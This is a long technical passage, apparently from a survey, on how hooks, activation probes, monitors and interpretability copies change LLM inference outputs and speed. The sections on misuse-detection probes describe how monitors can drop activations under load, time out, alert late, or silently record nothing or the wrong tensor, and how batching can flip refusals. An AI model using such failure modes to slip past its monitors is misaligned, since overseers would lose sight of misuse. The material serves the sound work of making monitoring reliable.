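A fair test needs a run with the hooks completely removed. In DMI-Lib, the operator chooses the hooks before the run, and the compiled model contains no copying kernels for any hooks not chosen. OrigaMI can switch a tool off within microseconds while the engine is running, but this only stops the tool's own kernels. If the tool had split a fused kernel, the two halves stay separate. Comparing OrigaMI's output with the tool on and off might then show no difference, because the engine would use the split kernels in both runs.

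Blum and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing OrigaMI with an unmodified copy of vLLM. Without steering tools, which deliberately change activations, the two produced the same tokens, though this is a weaker result than bitwise identity. Qwen3-8B ran slightly faster with some tools than without them, which they traced to a change in how the data lined up in memory.

vLLM can save compiled code and reuse it the next time it starts, but DMI-Lib currently requires users to turn this feature off. If the run without hooks reuses code saved from an earlier configuration, it may differ from the run with hooks for reasons unrelated to the hooks. Turning the feature off in both runs removes this difference.

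## How a rounding difference changes a model's answer

Yu and colleagues found that some hooks change the bits of a model's output. Most rounding differences do not change the text, but occasionally one replaces a single token, and the model then continues its answer from a different word. An instrument might cause this just by slowing the engine down, even if it does not change the arithmetic itself.

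### Why the order of addition matters

A bfloat16 number has eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 the format can represent only even numbers. The exact sum of 256 and 1 is 257, halfway between 256 and 258. Processors normally round such ties to the number whose last binary digit is 0, which here is 256. Adding 1 twice therefore leaves 256 unchanged, but adding the ones together first does not:

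$$(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, \qquad 256 + (1 + 1) = 258$$

In 32-bit precision, both orders give 258.

A language model adds up thousands of products to compute a single activation. GPU kernels usually keep the running total in 32 bits and round it to bfloat16 at the end, so the effect is rarely as large as in this example. Adding the products in a different order typically changes the last few digits of the 32-bit total, and the stored bfloat16 number changes only if the total was close to a rounding boundary.

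### How other requests change the sum

The kernels that a language model uses to generate text normally add in a fixed order, as long as the input has the same shape. In September 2025, Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab showed in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that the unpredictable finishing times of a GPU's cores are not the main reason the order varies, although many programmers had assumed they were. The article's test program multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got bitwise identical results every time.

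The shape depends on the batch. A matrix multiplication kernel divides its output into tiles and assigns each tile to a core. A large batch has enough tiles to keep every core busy, so each core can compute its sums from beginning to end. A small batch may have too few, and the kernel then splits each sum among several cores and adds their partial results. For a sum of eight products, the two orders might be

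$$((((((p_1+p_2)+p_3)+p_4)+p_5)+p_6)+p_7)+p_8$$

$$(((p_1+p_2)+p_3)+p_4)+(((p_5+p_6)+p_7)+p_8)$$

The other requests' numbers don't enter this sum. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) explains that most GPU kernels add numbers in the same order for every item in a batch of a given shape. With these kernels, the other requests affect the rounding only through the number of tokens they add to the batch.

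*Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) gives a sense of the size of this effect. Running a prompt in a batch of 50 instead of alone changed at least one token's score by 0.28 on average and changed the top-scoring token for 1.0% of prompts.

Users can't see or control the batch, which changes with the traffic on the server. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged at Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

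### When two tokens swap places

In greedy decoding, the top token changes only if rounding reverses the order of the leading scores. Call the two highest scores s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub>, and suppose that a different batch shifts them by δ<sub>1</sub> and δ<sub>2</sub>. The tokens swap places if

$$\delta_2 - \delta_1 > s_1 - s_2$$

Two scores swap order only if the gap between them changes by more than its original size. If no score moves by more than ε, a swap is possible only when the gap is less than 2ε.

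Suppose the top two scores are 21.125 and 21 (these numbers are invented). Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers in this range are 0.125 apart. If the first score falls by one step and the second rises by one, they become 21 and 21.125, and the software picks the other token. If the scores were 25 and 21, the same shifts would not change which token it picks.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case in which the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. The first run's probabilities correspond to a score gap of about 0.125, the same as in the invented example.

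After a swap, the model computes every later token from a different text. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, examined whether small errors build up before a swap. Errors could in principle accumulate in the KV cache, where an engine saves the attention keys and values of earlier tokens. They compared the cache of a request in a batch with a reference computed in a fixed order. The difference stayed small and flat until the first changed token, where it jumped 41-fold in the keys of Llama-3.1-8B's last layer.

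Chu and colleagues found that batching changed between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens across five models and three sets of questions, counting only positions where the preceding text was still the same. In the Llama and ordinary Qwen models, the replacement token was always one of the top three candidates.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured how this depends on precision in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026). They ran a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on the same text both alone and in a batch of 32. When they ran the text alone twice as a control, no token changed. The table covers 32,640 token predictions in each format. Float16 is a 16-bit format that keeps 10 bits of a number's fraction, three more than bfloat16.

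| Format | Smallest nonzero change in the gap | Top tokens that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Bfloat16 | 0.0625 | 320 |
| Float16 | 0.0078125 | 45 |
| 32-bit | 0.000001 | 0 |

The smallest change is exactly eight times larger in bfloat16 than in float16, as expected from its three fewer bits of precision. In a separate float16 test, all 62 changed tokens came from the 4.3% of predictions with a gap below 0.05.

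Even a rare swap affects many answers, because each answer has many tokens. If each token has a chance p of changing, the chance that an answer of n tokens changes somewhere is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also tested a version of the model trained on school maths problems. Batching changed 197 of about 30,000 tokens, or 0.65%. At the average answer length of 119 tokens, the formula gives a 54% chance that an answer changes, and 53.8% of answers did change.

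### Accuracy and length in twelve settings

A swap is more likely to occur in a longer answer, and it can affect more text. In June 2025, Yuan and colleagues tested four models with greedy decoding in 12 settings, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. Two of the models were reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer.

The table gives the standard deviation across the 12 settings on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems. For length, it gives the average of each problem's standard deviation.

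| | Bfloat16 | Float16 | 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 points | 5.74 points | 0 |
| Accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 points | 0 | 0 |
| Answer length, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9,190 tokens | 5,990 tokens | 0 |
| Answer length, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 211 tokens | 48 tokens | 0 |

The accuracy figures are less alarming than they look, because each problem is worth 3.3 points, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. On MATH500, a larger set, the reasoning model's accuracy varied by only 1.04 points in bfloat16, even though more than 90% of its answers differed between settings. In 32-bit precision, 2.2% of the answers differed.

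### Fixing the order of addition

Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For matrix multiplication, the kernel divides the work the same way for every matrix shape, which reduces speed by about 20%.

Attention is harder, because with few requests the kernel has to split the keys among cores to keep the GPU busy. An ordinary kernel might divide 1,000 keys into four groups of 250 in one batch and use a different number of groups in another. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the group size instead. If that size is 256, it always divides 1,000 keys into three groups of 256 and one of 232.

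With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the kernels took 42 seconds to do what vLLM normally did in 26, though Thinking Machines Lab had put little effort into optimising them.

Other methods try to reduce this slowdown. Gond and colleagues found that a single request for deterministic output forced ten ordinary requests in the same batch through the slower kernels too. Total speed fell to 415 tokens per second, from 931 when none of the 11 requests required determinism. Their system, LLM-42, generates tokens at full speed, recomputes them in batches of a fixed shape, and goes back if any token differs. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to fixed shapes from the start. In its tests, LLM-42 did well when few requests needed deterministic output, but was slower than batch-invariant kernels when all of them did.

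Yuan and colleagues instead stored a model's weights in 16 bits and did all the arithmetic in 32 bits. Fewer than 3.4% of answers then differed between settings. The order of the additions can still vary, but the rounding errors are so small that they rarely exceed the gap between the top two tokens' scores.

### How a delay could change the output

Batch dependence gives an instrument another way to change the text. Suppose a hook copies an activation without altering any rounding, but makes each step slightly longer:

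1. Each request takes longer to finish, and new ones keep arriving at the same rate, so more requests are in progress at once.
2. The engine computes larger batches, or a request shares a given step with a different number of others.
3. Some kernels choose a different order of addition for the new shape.
4. The scores change slightly, and two nearly tied tokens swap places.

Serving engines continually regroup requests into batches. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how a long request advances one token at a time alongside other requests, so the batch can change between any two tokens of an answer.

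A standard result from queueing theory, Little's law, gives the average number of requests in progress as the arrival rate multiplied by the time each one takes. If six requests arrive per second and each needs 512 tokens, DMI-Lib's small slowdown of Llama-3.1-8B would raise the average number in progress from

$$6 \times 512 \times 0.0070 \approx 21.5 \quad\text{to}\quad 6 \times 512 \times 0.0073 \approx 22.4$$

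This leaves out the time to process the prompts. Even if the average hardly changed, a delay of a few milliseconds could make a new request join one step earlier or later in another request's answer.

None of these studies tests the whole chain, so it is an inference that a hook's delay changes the text in this way. Gond and colleagues tested the part from traffic onward. They ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then again with six arriving per second, and generated 512 tokens for each. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and some answers matched completely. After the first difference, the texts quickly diverged.

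The effect resembles a race condition, except that the delay changes which requests the engine computes together and not which thread acts first.

A larger batch doesn't always change the rounding. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, batches of 16, 32 and 64 all gave the same results, presumably because the kernels used the same order. Text length also mattered. With texts of 512 tokens, batching changed nothing at any batch size they tried. With 384 tokens, a batch of 32 changed nothing, but batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap at more than half of the positions. An engineer who tested a hook only at 512 tokens could therefore miss a difference that users would encounter with texts of other lengths.

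Batch-invariant kernels can help separate the effect of batch size from the hook's effect on the arithmetic. If an engineer uses them both with and without the hook, batch size should no longer affect the output, so any remaining difference probably comes from a change in the arithmetic, such as a broken kernel fusion. Without such kernels, a comparison under live traffic also needs two runs without the hook as a control.

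### A different sample or a different average

Thinking Machines Lab treats nondeterminism as a bug to fix. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) disagree, arguing that a language model represents a range of possible answers and that engineers should aim to keep the distribution of answers stable, even if individual answers vary. By that standard, an instrument does harm if it makes the model less accurate or less likely to refuse harmful requests, but not if it only swaps one plausible answer for another.

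Swaps occur between tokens that the model rates almost equally, so there is no obvious reason for them to make answers worse. Much of the evidence fits this. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) reports that up to 9.8% of answers to school maths problems changed between right and wrong from run to run on a busy server. Accuracy stayed between 61.0% and 64.3%, so many of the changes must have cancelled out.

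Random sampling doesn't remove the effect. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) found that batching noticeably changes token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, which changes how often the software draws those tokens. But if batching only replaces one sample with another, averaging over more answers should reduce the differences between settings. Yuan and colleagues tested this on AIME 2024 with six combinations of batch size and GPU count. With 16 answers per problem, the reasoning model's average accuracy in bfloat16 had a standard deviation of 1.72 points. With 64 answers, it fell to 0.37 points, lower than the 0.74 they measured in 32-bit precision, so the remaining variation was probably mostly chance.

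Even a rare change could matter if it turned a refusal into compliance with a dangerous request. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) first studied three small models with greedy decoding. Automatic scoring suggested that batching changed safety-related answers more often than other answers. Kadadekar then reviewed 63 apparent changes by hand and judged only 17 to be real, an overall rate of about 0.16%.

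In a wider test of 15 models, 159 answers changed from compliance to refusal and 81 changed the other way. But in an experiment that varied which requests ran together, 28 of 31 changes were in the unsafe direction, so the direction seems to depend on the models and the test. The batching experiment found no change in average behaviour, though it could not have detected a shift smaller than about 4.7 percentage points, and Kadadekar could confirm that the requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases. The cause was clearer, because when Kadadekar reran 55 sensitive cases, 22 labels changed with ordinary kernels and none changed with batch-invariant kernels.

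Larger numerical errors tend to make a model worse. Wang, Ni and colleagues replaced kernels in 13 models, including some for images and speech, with faster versions that had passed a standard accuracy test (*Understanding the Impact of Tolerance Threshold in Automated GPU Kernel Optimization*, November 2026). At least one output changed in 55% of 2,739 trials. Accuracy moved by no more than half a point in 94.7% of trials. In the other trials, it fell 121 times and rose 24 times.

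Eleven of the drops exceeded 50 points. Some were plainly faults rather than ordinary rounding. For example, two kernels produced invalid scores for 840 of 1,000 questions.

Wang and colleagues also added random noise to the outputs of particular operations in Gemma-4-12B and found that the effect depended on where they added it. They ran the model in float16 on multiple-choice questions, with noise of up to 0.01 in each number. Noise after one of the normalisation steps changed 73.6% of the answers and reduced accuracy by 47 points, while the same amount of noise in the final token scores changed none. A small error in the middle of a model can grow in later layers, so an engineer can't judge a hook's effect from the size of the rounding error alone.

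A fixed change in the computation could also push results consistently in one direction. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compared three models with and without the KV cache. The two methods are mathematically equivalent but add numbers in a different order. In float16, every answer differed, and accuracy on school maths problems was higher with the cache in 8 of 9 conditions. Answers were limited to 128 tokens, so part of the accuracy difference may come from which answers finished within the limit. The paper treats the accuracy figures as a sign of bias between the two methods, not as a measure of reasoning ability.

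This matters more for a hook that always splits the same fused kernel than for one that only adds delay. Splitting the kernel changes the same calculation in every request, so the rounding errors may share a direction. A delay moves requests among batch sizes that already occur in normal traffic.

Testing for a small shift in the average takes many questions. Suppose a hook changes 9.8% of answers between right and wrong, as in the busiest runs above, and each change is equally likely to help or hurt. On N questions, the difference in accuracy between a run with the hook and one without it then has a standard deviation of

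$$\sqrt{\frac{0.098}{N}}$$

For GSM8K, the school maths test of 1,319 questions used in several of these studies, this is about 0.9 points. An operator who saw accuracy fall by one point after turning on a hook could not tell from a single pair of runs whether the hook caused the drop.

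## Activation probes left on during live traffic

An operator who wants to catch misuse has to monitor every request, so the activation probes stay on all the time. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use probes this way. Their users only get responses from the monitored model, so any evaluation run without the probes describes a slightly different system from the one people use.

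### Why operators use them

Kramár and colleagues point out that using a second language model to check every conversation for misuse could double the cost of a service if that model is as capable as the first. They used activation probes, which reuse the first model's own activations, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes performed about as well as Gemini models reading the same prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

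The simplest probes failed on long prompts. One that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, presumably because the harmless tokens diluted the few harmful ones. The probe that Google's researchers selected, which averages scores over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, missed 3%.

A probe can also be used to select requests for further checking. The system accepts a request if the probe's score is below one threshold, treats it as an attack if the score is above a higher one, and sends anything in between to a language model. One such combination made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. Anthropic also found that probes work well as a first stage, with "virtually no additional computational cost".

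These figures cover the cost of running the classifier. Kramár and colleagues do not report in their main text how much the probes slow Gemini down or whether its responses stay the same.

### Reflection AI's measurements

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), a newer account from the AI company Reflection AI, gives more detail about speed. It describes a probe trained on the company's 501-billion-parameter model, Beam.

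The probe reads the residual stream as it enters one layer, a vector of 5,120 numbers per token, and reduces it to 64 numbers. It uses these to update a memory of the conversation, then gives the current token a harm score. The probe has about 350,000 parameters. With a threshold chosen to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations, it detected 93.1% of harmful passages. Kimi K3, a language model that read the text instead, detected 72.7%.

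For the speed test, Alfano and colleagues ran Beam on four GPUs with up to 64 simultaneous users. The system held back each token until the probe had scored it. When the probe shared a GPU with Beam, output fell by 4.8% at 64 users and by no more than 8% at any load. At 64 users, the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

Moving the probe to a fifth GPU reduced the loss of output to 0.6%, but output per GPU was then about 20% lower than with four GPUs and no probe.

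The benchmark measured speed but did not check whether Beam's text changed. A bitwise comparison would be worthwhile, because the hook on the residual stream and the delay could each alter the rounding.

### Stopping a request or only observing it

Undercurrent, an open-source library for running activation probes on live models, offers two modes. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, calls them inline and asynchronous.

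The engine waits for an inline probe's score and can stop the request if the score is too high. An asynchronous probe receives activations through a queue and runs on separate threads, so the model normally continues without waiting. This kind of probe can record a problem but can't stop the response.

The time that inline probes add to each generated token is roughly

$$\Delta \approx \sum_e m_e\,(t_c + t_{p,e})$$

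where the sum covers all the inline probes, m<sub>e</sub> is the number of activations that probe e reads per token, t<sub>c</sub> is the time to copy one activation to the main processor, and t<sub>p,e</sub> is the time the probe spends on it.

Khatri measured the probe times on a laptop processor with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. A probe that only calculated the length of the activation vector took about 24 µs per activation. A small neural network, closer to a real classifier, took about 160 µs. Eight of these networks added 1.28 ms per token, about 2.7% of the 47 ms GPT-2 took to produce one.

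The measurements of overall speed were too noisy to show such a small effect. Speed without probes varied between repeats with a standard deviation of 5%, and several runs with probes were faster than the average run without them. Khatri therefore gives no figure for overall overhead.

Khatri also did not measure the overhead on a GPU, where it would probably matter more. In the DMI-Lib tests, an unmonitored Llama-3.1-8B took 7.0 milliseconds per token. If the eight probes still needed 1.28 milliseconds, they would add 18%, not counting the time for copying. They would also have to score every request in the batch, which would add about 20 milliseconds to each step if 16 requests were scored one after another. On vLLM, Undercurrent uses Python hooks, so the engine also has to run without CUDA graphs.

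### When a probe can't keep up

Asynchronous probes avoid slowing the model only if they can process activations as fast as they arrive. Khatri tested a slower probe, which paused for 100 milliseconds on each activation, about twice as long as GPT-2 took to produce a token. The probe's queue could hold four activations. When the queue is full, Undercurrent can discard the oldest queued activation, reject the new one or make the model wait.

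| When the queue is full | Activations processed | Activations lost | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No probe | – | – | 21.3 |
| Discard the oldest | 479 | 529 | 20.6 |
| Reject the newest | 503 | 505 | 19.7 |
| Make the model wait | 1,008 | 0 | 9.9 |

A probe that needs 100 milliseconds per activation can handle at most 10 activations per second, and GPT-2 produced about 21. The operator therefore had to choose between losing about half of the observations and halving the model's speed.

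Arm's trace units and DMI-Lib involve the same trade-off. Losing half of the activations may be acceptable when collecting statistics, but it is more serious for a misuse detector, because the harmful passage might be in the lost half. Undercurrent counts every lost activation, so the operator at least knows that the record is incomplete.

### One slow probe delays the whole batch

An operator can set a time limit for an inline probe. If the probe has not returned a score by then, Undercurrent either lets the request continue or stops it, depending on the setting.

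On vLLM, waiting for one probe stalls every request in the batch, including any without a probe. For serving many requests at once, Khatri recommends either asynchronous probes or inline probes without a time limit. Such an inline probe can still hold up the engine for as long as it runs, so it needs to be fast.

After five timeouts or errors in a row, Undercurrent logs a warning and switches the probe to the mode without a time limit. As Khatri describes it, the switch could make matters worse, because a slow probe can then delay each token by more than the old limit allowed.

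Stopping a request also takes longer on vLLM. The engine schedules a whole step before it checks for stopped requests, so the model produces at least one more token after the probe flags the request.

### Intended and unintended effects

A probe that stops a harmful request changes the output, but this is not a probe effect because the operator intended the change. In one of Khatri's examples, a probe for toxic language scored an insult at 0.991. The response ended after one token, a line break, though 20 were allowed.

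A false alarm is harder to classify. Reflection AI's probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, or about 18. If the operator stopped those sessions, the classifier would be at fault, since the stopping mechanism would have worked as designed. Better training or a higher threshold could reduce false alarms, but changing how the engine copies activations would not.

The classifier can also alert too late or not at all. Of the 2,828 harmful conversations in Reflection AI's test, 795 triggered their first alert only after the first harmful passage, and 168 triggered none.

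A time limit can cause a genuine probe effect. Suppose the operator has told Undercurrent to stop any request that the probe hasn't scored within 250 milliseconds. If the main processor is busy, the probe may run too slowly, and a harmless request that would have succeeded without the probe may fail. Delays to other users' requests and any changes in rounding are also unintended.

An operator can measure the unintended effects separately by letting the probe score requests without acting on the scores, then comparing the responses with those from an engine without a probe. Finding failures caused by the time limit would still require a separate test with stopping turned on.

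### A monitor that wasn't running

A monitor that never runs would pass such a comparison, because it can't change anything. *Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) describes a monitor that recorded nothing but passed the test meant to show that it was working.

Their monitors measure how much compression distorts the KV cache, rather than looking for harmful requests. In June, a corrupted cache had disrupted traffic on one of the group's production servers. The model kept generating text, so the problem became visible only when its agents began to fail at their tasks.

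In tests by Wei and colleagues on Qwen2.5-7B with CUDA graphs on, monitoring every layer at every step reduced throughput by 52.8%. It also raised the 99th-percentile wait for the first token by 138.6%.

With the graphs off, measuring one call in 16 reduced throughput by 19.6%, but measuring one in 64 reduced it by only 3.9%, which was within the noise. Wei and colleagues then measured one call in 64 with the graphs on. The overhead disappeared, but the monitor recorded no data during the entire workload.

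The cause was a Python `if` statement that decided whether to measure a given call. Replaying a graph doesn't run any Python, so if the condition was false during recording, the graph contained no measuring operations and none of its replays took measurements. The engine records a separate graph for each batch size, so a monitor like this could also measure every step at one batch size and none at another.

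The monitor passed the group's acceptance test, which required data from all 28 layers. But the data came from start-up, before the engine had recorded the graphs.

Wei and colleagues added a counter in the GPU's memory that goes up each time the measuring operations run, including during a replay. The new test compares this count with the number of calls that Python made. In one run that worked correctly, Python made 168 calls while the engine processed the prompts, one for each of 28 layers in six requests. The GPU count rose by 43,176, made up of those 168 calls and 43,008 more during replays. If the monitor had stopped working once the replays began, the GPU count would have risen by only 168.

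They also reduced the overhead of a working monitor. They used layer numbers, which don't change between replays, to choose which layers to measure, and they merged several dozen kernels into one. The table shows the results with CUDA graphs on.

| Monitor | Change in throughput | Change in 99th-percentile wait | Recorded data during replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, all 28 layers | −52.8% | +138.6% | Yes |
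| Original, one call in 64 | About zero | About zero | No |
| Merged kernel, all 28 layers | −10.16% | – | Yes |
| Merged kernel, one layer | −0.94% | −0.14% | Yes |

Both changes for the one-layer monitor were within the noise, so an operator could reasonably leave it on. But it doesn't measure the other 27 layers, so it could miss a fault there. As in Khatri's slow-probe test, the engine runs faster because the operator collects less data.

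These tests measured speed, not the model's text, which can change between runs of the same setup. In a separate experiment, with a larger model, Wei and colleagues restarted the server without changing anything else, and 2 of 8 greedy answers differed.

### Capturing the wrong tensor

A monitor can run at every step and still record the wrong values. This can easily happen when reading the residual stream of a Llama model in vLLM.

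To save time, vLLM postpones each layer's last addition to the residual stream and fuses it with the normalisation at the start of the next layer. Each layer therefore returns two tensors, the MLP's output and the residual stream before that output is added. A simple hook that saves the first tensor captures only the MLP's output. If a value in the stream is 5.0 and the MLP outputs 0.3, the hook records 0.3 instead of 5.3.

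The two tensors have the same shape, so an activation probe trained on the residual stream would still produce a score if given the wrong one. The mistake would not show in the model's responses, because the hook had not changed the model's computation.

Undercurrent adds the MLP's result to the residual stream and stores the sum in a new tensor. Writing the sum over the MLP's result would fix the reading error but change the model's computation, because the next layer would add the residual stream a second time. The hook also has to read both tensors before vLLM overwrites them.

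Wei and colleagues encountered other silent failures. One monitor overwrote its own records for each layer, another read GPU memory that held no valid data, and a third was attached to code that the model never used. In each case, the experiment finished normally and produced a plausible but wrong number. They now check that every intended layer has produced data and that the values are a sensible size before using the results.

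Comparing captures from two engines is a more direct way to detect a wrong tensor. Khatri runs the same model in Hugging Face Transformers and in vLLM, both in 32-bit precision, and requires the captured residual streams to agree within 0.1%. Capturing the MLP's output instead would give an error of roughly 100%. Undercurrent passed this test on two tiny models with random weights, one built like Llama and one like GPT-2. Other models may arrange their layers' outputs differently, so an operator should repeat the comparison on the model that will serve users.

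## Research copies and stand-in components that differ from the deployed model

Operators attach activation probes to the same model that answers their users. Interpretability researchers more often load a model's weights into software built for observation, and some replace parts of the model with components that are easier to understand. As with bond-out chips, the measurements then come from a different system from the one people use. The difference may be as small as a rounding error in the fifth decimal place or large enough to ruin the model's predictions.

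### A model rebuilt for observation

Until recently, the interpretability library TransformerLens ran its own implementation of a model instead of the model's original code. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, explains that its developers mapped every supported architecture onto a single transformer implementation. Researchers could then use the same named hook points on any model, such as the one for the residual stream entering a given layer. However, any divergence from the original code was "a latent source of bugs".

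Version 3.0, released in April 2026, keeps each model's Hugging Face code and attaches the hook points to it. The old implementation still works, but the developers plan to remove it in the next major version.

Researchers can still make mistakes when they use the original code. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, reports that version 4.54 of Hugging Face Transformers changed what each Llama and Qwen layer returns, from a tuple (a list of results) to a single tensor. This caused silent bugs in many experiments. Code that takes the first item gets the activations for the whole batch from the tuple, but only those for the first text from the tensor. Dumas's library, nnterp, tests the shapes of a model's outputs when it loads the model, and caught the change on the first day.

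### Different weights, same predictions

The old version of TransformerLens also rewrites a model's weights by default to make them easier to analyse. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* explains the reason for each step.

The first step removes the learned weights from LayerNorm, the normalisation that many transformers apply before each attention part and MLP. LayerNorm subtracts a vector's mean and divides the result by its typical size. It then multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. A matrix multiplication follows, so the library can multiply the normalisation weights into the matrix in advance. If x is the vector before the learned weights w and bias b, and W is the matrix, then

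$$(x \odot w + b)\,W = x\,\big(\mathrm{diag}(w)\,W\big) + bW$$

Suppose x is (1, −1), the normalisation weights are (2, 0.5), the bias is zero and one column of the matrix is (3, 4). The original model scales x to (2, −0.5) and computes 2 × 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 4. The copy leaves x unscaled, uses the column (6, 2) and computes 1 × 6 − 1 × 2 = 4. The outputs match, but a hook between the two operations reads (2, −0.5) in the original and (1, −1) in the copy. An activation probe trained on one model could give wrong scores on the other.

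The next step relies on LayerNorm subtracting the mean, which cancels any constant added to every number in the residual stream. The library therefore centres whatever each component writes there. This doesn't work with RMSNorm, a common alternative that divides the numbers by their root mean square without subtracting the mean. LayerNorm turns both (4, 2) and its centred version (1, −1) into (1, −1), but RMSNorm turns the first into about (1.26, 0.63) and leaves the second unchanged. TransformerLens's guidance is therefore to disable centring for models that use RMSNorm.

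The library also centres the final token scores, which subtracts the same number m from each of them. The probabilities stay the same, because

$$\frac{e^{s_i - m}}{\sum_j e^{s_j - m}} = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Comparing final scores is a good way to test whether a hook changes a model's output, but here the scores would differ even though the two models make identical predictions. Comparing probabilities is a better test in this case.

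The last step moves a constant out of the attention values. Attention weights add up to 1, so a constant added to every value appears in the output, and the library can add it there instead.

| Step | Predicted probabilities in exact arithmetic | Values that a hook reads differently |
|---|---|---|
| Folding normalisation weights | Same | Normalised activations |
| Centring what components write | Same with LayerNorm, different with RMSNorm | Residual stream |
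| Centring token scores | Same | Final scores |
| Moving the constant in attention values | Same | Attention values |

TransformerLens 3.0 leaves the weights unchanged unless the user asks for these steps, but some analyses need them. *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* warns that using the original weights to attribute a token's score to individual components gives wrong results. A researcher may therefore need one version of the model for the analysis and another to compare with the deployed system.

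### How closely the outputs match

TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* gives typical limits for the largest difference between version 3.0 and Hugging Face:

| Precision and attention code | Largest difference |
|---|---|
| 32-bit, unfused attention | Below 0.00005 |
| 32-bit, PyTorch's optimised attention | Below 0.0005 |
| Bfloat16, unfused attention | Below 0.01 |

The bfloat16 limit looks optimistic for large scores, because a single rounding step near 21 is 0.125.

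Even a tiny difference between a research copy and the original model can come from a bug rather than rounding. To tell which, TransformerLens recommends running both in 64-bit precision. A rounding difference should shrink by about eight orders of magnitude, while a bug's effect stays roughly the same size.

Errors can be larger in mixture-of-experts models, which contain several alternative MLPs per layer and choose a few of them for each token. A small rounding difference can change which ones the model chooses. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that the error in the scores of one such model, Mixtral, had a standard deviation of about 0.002 in half precision. It suggests leaving the weights unprocessed or using higher precision.

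All these comparisons use Hugging Face's code as the reference, but serving engines normally use fused attention, often in bfloat16. The old TransformerLens loads models in 32-bit precision by default, and researchers who want attention patterns need unfused attention. A copy can therefore match Hugging Face to four decimal places and still produce a different answer from the deployed model. To explain a particular answer, a researcher should feed the deployed model's exact text into the copy rather than let the copy generate its own.

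Speed matters less in research. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) reports that TransformerLens took 21 seconds to load Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 5 to 6 seconds for three other interpretability libraries. Once the model was loaded, a standard experiment took about a third of a second with all four. A delay also can't change how users' requests are grouped when a researcher is working alone.

### Replacing part of the model

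The copies described so far are meant to compute the same function as the original model, but a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder only approximates part of that model.

A sparse autoencoder converts an activation x into a much longer list of numbers f, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from that list:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

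The function σ sets most of the numbers to zero. Researchers call each entry of f a feature and hope that it corresponds to a recognisable concept. The reconstruction error, x − x̂, is the difference between the original activation and the rebuilt one.

A transcoder uses the same two equations, but to predict an MLP's output from its input. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* describes training one to minimise the squared difference between the MLP's real output and the prediction. A cross-layer transcoder reads the stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

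A researcher who only wants to know which features are active can compute them from a copied activation while the model continues with the original. This is passive reading, and the reconstruction error never enters the model. But if the researcher uses the substitute's output in place of the real one, the next layer receives the error. Let T<sub>i</sub> be the transcoder that replaces part f<sub>i</sub>, and let e<sub>i</sub> be its error. Then

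$$x_i + T_i(x_i) = x_i + f_i(x_i) - e_i = x_{i+1} - e_i$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the residual stream holds 5.00 and an MLP adds 0.30, but its transcoder adds only 0.27. The next MLP then receives 5.27 instead of 5.30. If it outputs twice the amount by which its input exceeds 5, it adds 0.54 instead of 0.60. If this second MLP is also replaced by a transcoder whose output is 10% too low, the transcoder adds only 0.486, and the stream ends at 5.756 instead of 5.900. The total error is 0.144, although the two transcoders were off by only 0.03 and 0.06 when tested separately.

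### How much worse the model predicts

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) replaced the MLPs of a small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters, with transcoders and measured the rise in next-token loss. This loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The original model's loss was 2.71.

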